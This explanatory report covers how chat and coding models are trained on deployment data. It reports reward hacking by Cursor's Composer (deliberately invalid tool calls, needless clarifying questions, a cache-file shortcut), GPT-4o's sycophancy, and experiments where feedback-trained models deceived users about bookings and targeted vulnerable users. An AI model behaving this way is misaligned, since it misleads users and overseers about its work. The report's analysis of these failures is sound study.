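# Whether training data taken from deployment escapes deliberate design and safety review

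## What is deployment-derived training data, and what would count as reviewing it?

Deployment-derived training data comes from people or systems using a released model. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot run on large language models, which produce text by predicting, one word at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers release new versions several times a year and train them partly on records of how people used earlier versions. These records include conversations, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, code suggestions that users accepted or edited, and sessions in which a model worked as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser.

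Deployment-derived data is only one source of training data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists two others, public internet content and material from third parties, and groups users with human trainers and researchers as the remaining source. Unlike the trainers, users are not trying to shape a model. Anthropic trains Claude on a list of principles, one of which reads "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone's privacy", according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. This is an explicit training objective, a behaviour that the developer has written down and deliberately trains for, and anyone can read it and object to it. A million conversations can also change how the next model behaves, without containing any such written objective. Whether anyone examines that change as closely as a written principle is a factual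 question, and the answer may vary between companies and stages of training.

Training broadly has two stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over a very large collection of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next word. Post-training then shapes how the model responds and acts. Anthropic describes two techniques for it. In fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of appropriate answers. In a reinforcement learning loop, the model generates several responses to one prompt, and human reviewers evaluate them for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Reinforcement learning turns such judgements into a reward signal, a score for each output, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

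### From the chat window to the next model

Suppose a tenant asks ChatGPT to draft a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. She pastes in her address, finds the first draft too timid, asks for a firmer one, and presses the thumbs-up button under the second. OpenAI and its competitors describe in outline what can happen to such a conversation afterwards, but none publishes every step.

The first step is collection, which takes in more than the words users type. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists the entire conversation, the user's style settings and data from the company's browser extension as usable for training. It excludes the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies that content into the chat. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* has a longer list, which includes the model's thinking steps and the pages a user shares from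 a browser. Google also trains on chats that people import from other companies' chatbots, so Gemini's training data can contain answers that a rival's model wrote.

The opt-out check comes next. ChatGPT shares data for training by default on Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and switching this off affects only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Even after a user opts out, rating an answer, as the tenant did with a thumbs-up, may send the entire conversation into training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The version of that page dated 13 March 2026 did not include this paragraph. The difference may reflect a change of practice or only a fuller description of an old one.

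Next, the developer reduces the personal information. Anthropic detaches chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data. OpenAI promises "steps to reduce" personal information but gives little detail. As the companies describe them, these measures would protect the tenant by removing her address, but would leave the tone of the letter unchanged.

Selection is the least documented step. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025, too many for people to read everything they write, so OpenAI must use some rule to select conversations. Google says human reviewers see a subset of chats. OpenAI says it filters hate speech, adult material and spam out of public web content, but gives no comparable list for conversations.

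The data that survives, including the letter, becomes training examples or reward signals, which the developer mixes with a large amount of other training data. Meta adds new data to its AI training on a rolling basis and gives no single date on which use began. Its data comes from public sources, licensed partners, users' interactions and synthetic data (text or images that models generate). Anthropic may use the same material at more than one stage of training and again for later models.

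Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and the developer tests a candidate before releasing it to users. Anthropic says these tests include deliberate stress-testing and fixed sets of questions that measure how well and how safely each model performs. The tests evaluate the model's outputs and don't use the tenant's letter. If she later deletes the conversation, Anthropic's policy for Claude would keep it out of future training, but the weights it has already altered would stay as they are. This is a reason to care about checks that happen before training.

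### Imitation, reaction, prompt

The tenant's conversation can enter a model in three quite different ways, and a reviewer would have to look for something different in each.

The developer can use it as an example for the model to imitate. Training then adjusts the weights to raise log *p*(*y* | *x*), the log-probability that the model assigns to a good response *y* given the request *x*. The response may be the draft she approved, a version she edited, or one that a reviewer wrote; Google's reviewers suggest better responses for this purpose. Coding assistants supply many such examples. The data GitHub may collect from Copilot include outputs "accepted or modified by you", so a programmer who accepts a suggestion and fixes one line has unintentionally produced a corrected example. With imitation, someone who reads the pair can at least see what the model will be trained to copy, though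 not every wider habit it may learn along with it.

Her reaction can be used instead. A thumbs-up becomes a high score and a thumbs-down a low one, either directly or through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict users' ratings and then scores new answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise the average of *r*(*x*, *y*), the reward for answer *y* to request *x*, over the answers that the model itself produces. The record contains the tenant's rating but not her reason for it. She may have liked the firmness of the letter, its length, or a remark that she was plainly in the right. Training strengthens any trait that correlates with approval across many conversations, whether or not anyone at the company would have chosen it. OpenAI used ratings of this kind in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had become excessively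 flattering.

On the prompt route, the developer keeps only the user's request and does not use the user's opinion of the original answer. The new model writes several letters to the landlord, and a grader scores them. The grader can be a person, another model that applies written criteria, or, for code, an automatic test. The developer designs the grader and so sets the standard, while users determine which situations the model practises on. The claim that usage data bypasses deliberate design is therefore weakest here. It still partly holds, because a grader can have flaws and a model can learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

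OpenAI tells individual users in its terms that it "may use your content to train our models", wording that covers all three routes. Anthropic's description of its reinforcement learning loop starts from "a given prompt" and does not specify whether users wrote it. A person can therefore know that a company trains on chats without knowing whether it copies its users' text, optimises for their approval or borrows their questions.

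### Who trains on what by default

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey, covers 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence for Amazon was thinner because its written policies did not address this, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. All six typically exempted enterprise customers' data. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying organisations get privacy by default and everyone else has to ask for it, if it is offered at all.

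Anthropic was the last of the six to change. Until 2025 it trained on Claude conversations only if the user had opted in, apart from chats that users submitted as feedback or that its safety checks flagged. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presented the new arrangement as a choice. Existing users saw a pop-up and, after 8 October 2025, had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), a memo for a project that tracks changes to online terms, classed the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because training goes ahead unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions are accurate. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. Its July 2026 policy summary, part of *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, repeated that users control this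 use of their conversations.

GitHub followed in spring 2026. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) set 24 April as the date from which data from its individual Copilot plans would train models unless users opted out. The main terms of five developers now look like this:

| Developer | Used for training unless the user objects | Left out | Usable even after an opt-out |
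|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro; Codex, its coding agent | Business, Enterprise, Edu and API use; Temporary Chat | The whole conversation around a rating |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max, and Claude Code on those plans | Work, government, education and API use; Incognito chats | Rated conversations; chats flagged for safety review |
| Google | Gemini chats and uploads while the Keep Activity setting is on | Temporary chats; Gemini Live audio and video, unless the user opts in | Feedback, with the last 24 hours of chats |
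| Meta | Conversations with Meta AI; public posts | Private messages on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger | No general opt-out specified |
| GitHub | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Copilot Business and Enterprise; enterprise-owned repositories | None listed |

Some entries need explanation. In its March 2025 notice, Google described the activity setting as on by default for adults, and it has separate terms for business, education and public-sector accounts. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you tell AI* (2026) has since reported that Google will also train by default on photos and other material people upload through Search, unless they opt out. Meta's position depends on where the user lives. Fortune (2025) reported that Europeans could opt out when the company began training on their public posts on 27 May 2025, whereas PolitiFact said there is no opt-out for public content. Anthropic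 may use flagged chats to train the models that its safeguards team runs to detect misuse, which is different from training the next Claude on them. GitHub's exemption for private repositories covers code "at rest", so code that Copilot processes while its owner is working can still be used for training.

### Five questions to ask of any such data

The word "review" covers several activities, and a company can do one of them well and skip another. Five questions keep them apart:

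1. Did the developer state a purpose for training on the data?
2. Did a named person or group approve it?
3. Did anyone examine the data before training?
4. Did the developer test the effect before release?
5. Can an outsider check?

"Escaping review" can mean failing any one of these. One company might state its purpose and test the finished model thoroughly without anyone looking at the data, while another might study the data carefully and publish nothing. So the charge can be true of a model on one question and false on another.

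The purposes stated in the published terms are broad enough to fit almost any change in a model. GitHub wants more accurate and secure code suggestions, and Meta wants models that are accurate, relevant and safe. To be useful to a reviewer, a stated purpose would have to specify which behaviour the data should change and how.

Approval means that someone with the power to refuse said yes, and that a record shows who. A user's consent doesn't count, because a user who leaves a data-sharing setting on agrees to share her conversations without knowing what the next model will become. None of the developers' consumer terms names an approver, but this is weak evidence about what happens inside the companies, since a privacy notice wouldn't normally name one.

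Examining data can mean anything from an automatic search for phone numbers to an analysis of the whole dataset. Google's reviewers judge whether individual responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful. OpenAI lets authorised staff access content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out, and logs that access. Reading conversations one by one is a good way to find bad answers but a poor way to find a slight bias that recurs across a million acceptable ones, which is the main concern when models are trained on user reactions.

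Testing the effect of new data requires a comparison, ideally between the same model with and without that data, and a measure of the behaviour that changed. GitHub provides a rare public example. Before training on its customers' interaction data, it trained on data from employees of Microsoft, its parent company, and saw acceptance rates rise in multiple languages. This is evidence of an effect, but acceptance is itself a user reaction, and programmers can accept insecure code.

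Outsiders can learn little about this. King and colleagues concluded that the policies often lack essential information, though they did not examine model cards, the developers' technical documents on particular models, which may contain some answers. European law now requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. To answer the other four questions, an outside researcher would need to know the rule used to select the conversations, how they were used in training, and the results of the tests that followed, but these companies' consumer terms include none of this.

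## How did user ratings change GPT-4o's behaviour in April 2025?

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025, when about 500 million people used the chatbot each week. OpenAI rolled out an update to it on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they needed correction. It also fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the company's focus on "short-term feedback". A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and described the training and the tests before release.

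### What the update combined

OpenAI makes each of these updates by running new post-training on an existing base model. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them and evaluate the result as a single model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The relative weight of each signal shapes the resulting model.

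The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and the freshness of the training data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not describe that primary signal or publish any reward weights.

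Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this might happen. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler asks ChatGPT whether her letter is ready to send. A candid reply warns her that one of her threats has no legal basis, and a flattering reply calls the letter superb. Let the total reward be *R* = *r*(primary) + *w* × *r*(users), where *w* is the weight on user ratings.

| Reply (illustrative scores) | Primary signal | User ratings | Total at *w* = 0 | Total at *w* = 0.5 |
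|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Without user ratings, the candid reply has the higher total score. The flattering reply overtakes it when the weight on user ratings, *w*, rises above 0.4. At 0.5 the flattering reply is ahead, although the candid one still scores higher on the primary signal.

In the same example, testing each change separately can miss the problem. If two changes each add 0.25 to the weight on approval, either one alone leaves the candid reply ahead, by 0.80 to 0.73, but together they bring *w* to 0.5 and the candid reply loses its lead. The real changes to memory and data would not have acted simply through one weight, but OpenAI describes the same pattern, in which individually harmless changes combined to cause harm.

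It is unclear how much of the change came from the ratings, because OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published no comparison of the model with and without the new signal. It is also unclear how new the signal was. OpenAI's first post described thumbs ratings as something it already used to teach its models, while its second called the reward signal "additional". In the blog entry *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time after collecting them for years. OpenAI had also used user preferences in another way. It showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices, according to people involved in the training cited in To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People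 Loved*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. The April signal therefore probably strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had.

### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not made this work part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) point out in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that a sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had built one in 2022. Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

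Expert testers came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, in sessions it informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says this testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but if the employees are right, people inside OpenAI had identified the problem before release.

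The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, such as help with an attack. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. It used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. A model could praise a well-meaning user's bad idea without breaking any rule that these tests enforced. OpenAI chose its version from a handful of candidates with the highest scores on intelligence and safety.

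In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers and patterns of use. The candidate, which staff called HH, did best. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

This result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the A/B test partly measured what the training had just rewarded. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups to see whether it was better. In the worked example, the flattering reply would score 0.9 in the test and the candid one 0.4, which would favour flattery more strongly than the training did. Because the test used real people's reactions, it could have exposed an update whose gains existed only in training scores. But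 it could not distinguish a model that people liked for its usefulness from one that they liked for its praise.

OpenAI then gave the numbers more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT.

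Users outside the test group noticed the sycophancy within days. One of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours, to a version from late March that staff called GG. GG was sycophantic too, but OpenAI made it the default again because going back further would have lost the March gains in mathematics, science and coding.

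### A deliberate signal with an untested effect

There is a good case that this update did not escape deliberate design. Engineers added the rating signal on purpose, tested it and judged it useful. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophantic behaviour. People who could have stopped the launch heard an objection and went ahead.

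*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states allege that the company worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency, and they cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence. These allegations go further than the press reporting, which supports the narrower charge that OpenAI gave enough weight to users coming back that it overrode a warning. The reporting does not show that anyone intended to train a sycophantic model.

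The argument that the change escaped review rests on its effect, which was to make the model agree with users more. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have written this down as a goal, and such a proposal would have contradicted the Model Spec before training began. Because the change was introduced as a rating signal, it was accepted as a better use of feedback. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions anyone examining the rated conversations to see what users had rewarded. The company evaluated the combined model but did not measure the behaviour that had changed. It also admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it tracks, which raises the question of which changes trigger a safety review.

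The second reading fits the evidence better, though both the tests and the decision to release the update were partly at fault. The human check produced a warning, which OpenAI discounted as subjective.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its 2 May post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as those with hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would sometimes let interested users try a model in an opt-in "alpha" phase before release, and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

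OpenAI published results from such tests three months later, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI explicitly trained the model to avoid sycophancy by scoring its responses to realistic conversations and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

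These are large improvements, but the numbers have the same weakness as the April A/B test. If OpenAI used the same scoring method in training as in evaluation, part of the gain could come from the model fitting the scorer. The measurements on real traffic make this less likely to explain the whole gain, but they are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that independent tests by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than its predecessor at detecting mental health issues, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations.

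In April, emotional reliance was one of the topics still in research at OpenAI. By October 2025, OpenAI had a separate test set for it, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared August's default model with an updated version launched on 3 October. OpenAI said it had worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts, and that the update cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%.

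The promise to block launches is harder for outsiders to verify, because OpenAI publishes no system card for a model it holds back. The known commercial pressure gives some reason to doubt the promise. Employees told the Times that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI has also kept training on user reactions. GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers a request, learns continuously from signals that include users' preference rates and their switches between models. This is a narrower use than rewarding the wording of answers, because the router only selects among models.

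GPT-4o stayed available to paying users until February 2026. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI retired it partly because the company found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. More of the internal record may emerge, because in June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed documents on subjects including user engagement and model sycophancy (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*).

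### Experiments on training for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated what can happen when a developer trains on user approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), published five months before the update. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, the model held conversations with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave positive or negative feedback. The researchers then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not pairs of answers to compare. They repeated this until the reward stopped rising.

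The simulations used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for harmful plans, and the model came to encourage violence and drug use. In booking conversations, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model claimed that the booking had succeeded. When users asked for advice on a risky choice, the model left out the bad consequences, and on political questions it agreed with extreme views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had rarely behaved harmfully outside the advice setting.

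In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details about their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An A/B test could miss this, because harmful answers to 2% of users raise the overall share of harmful answers by about two percentage points at most. GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because so many people received it, but flattery confined to a small group of vulnerable users could go unnoticed for much longer.

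The harmful models often scored close to the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the difference disappeared when 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training mix, improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making one.

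The experiment had no real users, and the researchers called the advice setting unrealistic. Except in the runs with added safety data, they trained only for approval, whereas OpenAI combined it with other signals. The results therefore show what approval can do when it dominates, but not how often this happens in products.

A later paper, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mathematically and finds that it makes a model more sycophantic when, before training, sycophantic answers are more common among the model's high-reward answers than among its answers overall. For example, if 30% of a model's answers flatter the user but 50% of its high-reward answers do, training will increase flattery.

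Training towards a deliberate objective can have similar side effects, which the written objective may not reveal. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models to sound warmer raised their rate of wrong answers to factual questions by about 8 percentage points, and by about 11 when the prompt also contained one of the user's beliefs.

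In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that preferences are the main source of sycophancy. They tested checkpoints from each training stage of three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on three sycophancy benchmarks. After fine-tuning on example answers but before preference training, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

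Their finding fits the sycophancy of GG, the version that OpenAI restored, but it doesn't rule out user ratings as a cause of the April change. The preference data in these open models came from prepared datasets rather than live ratings from the models' own users, and the models were far smaller than those behind ChatGPT. Similar benchmarks had also missed the targeted behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced. Yang and colleagues think that, because sycophancy appears early, more of the responsibility lies with developers, who choose the example answers, and less with users' tastes.

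## What happens when a coding model is retrained on its users every few hours?

OpenAI's hands-on testing of GPT-4o produced a warning before the April 2025 release. A faster schedule leaves less time for such testing. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, can collect its users' reactions, retrain a model on them and release the new version in about five hours. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), but the publications that describe its training use the old name.

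Cursor has trained two models on live use. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit as she types. Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code over many steps. Developers mostly train such agents in simulations, which are copies of software projects where the agent can't affect anyone. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who directs the agent. Cursor doesn't have to simulate that person when it trains on real sessions.

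### Tab and the reward for silence

Tab came first and has the simpler reward. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and a user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives an example in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion scores 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, or *p* − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion when *p* is above 25% and otherwise shows nothing. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

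The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users got about as much help with fewer interruptions. The engineers intended this result. The data came from users, but Cursor set the objective explicitly by choosing a target acceptance rate and writing it into a formula.

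### One cycle of Composer's training

Composer's reward is harder to define, since an agent's session can go well or badly in many ways. Each cycle has six steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them.
2. The editor records how they respond, for example whether they keep an edit or complain about it.
3. Cursor's software converts billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from these sessions into reward signals.
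4. The training system calculates from these signals how to adjust all the model's weights, and updates them.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the next cycle begins.

The list doesn't explain how step 3 works, which is the most important detail. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2 research lead Federico Cassano mentioned signals that a user was "happy or sad" about an output but would not describe the reward signal.

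Cursor retrains Composer this often because reinforcement learning works best on data from the version of the model being updated, and each update makes the existing data outdated. Jackson and colleagues say that training on outdated data would be harder and would make it more likely that a behaviour goes past the point where it helps. Live training only refines a model that is already good. Cassano pointed out that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. Composer therefore learns most of its skills in simulation, where Cursor can run many attempts at the same task and compare them.

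Jackson and colleagues report three gains from A/B tests of Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. The first two measure whether users were content. They are better evidence than a thumbs-up, because a programmer who keeps an edit has to keep working with it, but they don't measure whether the code is correct or secure. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error, and did not specify how long an edit had to stay in the codebase to count.

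### Broken calls and needless questions

Both of the reward hacks that Cursor reports came from gaps in the code that turned sessions into scores.

The first involved tool calls, the structured commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Suppose a success scores +1, a failure −1 and a discarded example 0. An honest attempt with a chance of success *p* is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1.

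| Chance of success (illustrative) | Honest attempt | Broken call before the fix | Broken call after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 60% | +0.2 | 0 | −1 |

Before the fix, a broken call was the better option for Composer whenever the chance of success was below 50%. Tab's reward has the same structure, with a score of 0 for showing nothing, but Cursor intended Tab to be able to decline, and Composer's ability to do so was accidental.

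Training can make broken calls more likely even though discarded examples don't reinforce them directly. Honest attempts at hard tasks score below zero on average, so training makes them less likely and the alternatives more likely. Cursor describes the broken calls as deliberate, but this process could produce them without any plan by the model. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. With the scores in the table, an honest attempt then has a higher average score than a broken call whenever its chance of success is above zero. Cursor has not explained how it found this hack.

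In the second, subtler hack, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so some increase in questions was welcome. A well-designed reward function would at some point discourage further questions, but because of a quirk, Cursor's never did. Without intervention, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

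This habit could also have raised the survival rate of edits, one of the measures in Cursor's A/B test. Suppose that 100 users ask for edits, that 80 of the edits are easy and 20 risky, and that users keep 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the risky ones. A model that attempts everything produces 84 lasting edits out of 100. If the model asks questions instead of making the risky edits, it produces 76 lasting edits out of 80, or 95%. The survival rate rises by 11 percentage points, but users get eight fewer lasting edits. There is no evidence that Composer 1.5's gains arose this way, but the survival rate means little unless Cursor also tracks how often the model edits.

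### Do real users expose cheating?

Cursor acknowledges that live training gives a model more to exploit than simulation does, because the model can raise its score through any flaw in how data is collected, converted into signals or used to calculate rewards. But it argues that cheating is harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats scores higher, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts the score. Real users want to finish their work, so each attempted hack effectively alerts Cursor to a flaw in the training system.

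There is some support for this. Cassano said that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and try tricks in the simulation that they don't use in production. Some tricks also depend on an artificial task. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (dated 18 May in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026) describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had removed from a program. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. A programmer's live request rarely has a hidden answer to find.

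But Cursor caught this simulated cheating with monitoring tools that use AI agents, so simulations can also be checked by means other than the benchmark. Monitoring also caught the second live hack, and Cursor does not credit user complaints with either discovery. Users were present in both live hacks, but the reward code discarded the evidence in the first and did not penalise the behaviour in the second. Jackson and colleagues' argument depends on a reward that "truly captures what users want", and the reward did not do so in either hack.

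Even a reward that accurately recorded users' judgements would include their mistakes. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A programmer can notice in that time that the code doesn't run, but a security hole or a fault that appears only with unusual input can stay hidden for months. An edit with a hidden flaw stays in the codebase and scores as well as a sound one. Training may even favour the flawed edit if the sound one takes longer to write or requires asking the user an extra question.

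In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, training rewarded false booking confirmations because the simulated users couldn't check them. Training on real users would likewise reward a coding agent for reporting passing tests it never ran if the user didn't check. Programmers can check, so the size of the problem depends on how often they do. Cursor expects agents to work longer between contacts with the user, who will then judge a finished result. A finished program is easier to test than a fragment, but the user is less likely to read every line.

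### What five hours leaves time for

Nobody can read all the data within a five-hour cycle. Even one billion tokens of English prose would be about 750 million words, which would take 10,000 people the full five hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers could read a sample, but a sample of 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. Automatic filters can search for passwords and personal details, and can compare one batch with the last, for instance by counting failed tool calls. Reviewers could study the data more slowly if Cursor keeps the records, but at one checkpoint every five hours, a reviewer who spent a week on one batch would finish more than 30 checkpoints too late.

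Catching problems therefore depends more on the tests before release, which have limits. Jackson and colleagues describe the risk as an update that is worse than the previous version. A comparison with the previous version can miss slow drift. If each checkpoint lost 0.2 points on a benchmark and the test tolerated losses of up to one point, the model could lose more than six points in a week without failing once. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older checkpoint would catch this.

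The choice of tests also matters. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), CursorBench consists of tasks from real sessions of Cursor's own engineers, with a median of 181 changed lines. A model that avoided most edits would probably do badly on it, but would do well on another test in the suite, which checks whether a model edits code when the user has only asked a question. The report describes CursorBench as "completely avoiding train-set contamination", but Cursor has disclosed that a snapshot of its codebase later entered the training data of another model, Grok 4.5, by accident and gave it an advantage on the benchmark. Cursor removed the data for future models and has since moved to a newer version, CursorBench 4.1. Nothing suggests that the error affected Composer's checkpoints, but it shows that training data can weaken a release test unnoticed.

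Unlike the data, the reward code is small enough for people to read, and it need not change in every cycle. A reviewer can list every way a session can end, including errors, questions and abandoned tasks, and check how each is scored. The reviewer can also calculate the reward for a few obviously bad strategies, such as breaking every difficult call. These checks would have exposed the first hack before it reached users.

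Monitoring has to cover behaviour that the reviewer did not foresee. It works best with measures that aren't used in the reward, such as the editing rate, and with limits that stop a release automatically, much as a pre-approved change plan sets limits for medical software. Cursor already does part of this in simulation. While training Composer 2, it watched for unexpected behaviour and sometimes added rewards in response, for example after the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments. Each added reward is a new explicit objective, which someone ought to approve. Jackson and colleagues don't say who approves a change to the reward or the release of a checkpoint.

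The cycle may not stay this short. Cassano expects to lengthen it as agents take on longer tasks, which would give reviewers more time.

### Safety documents for a moving model

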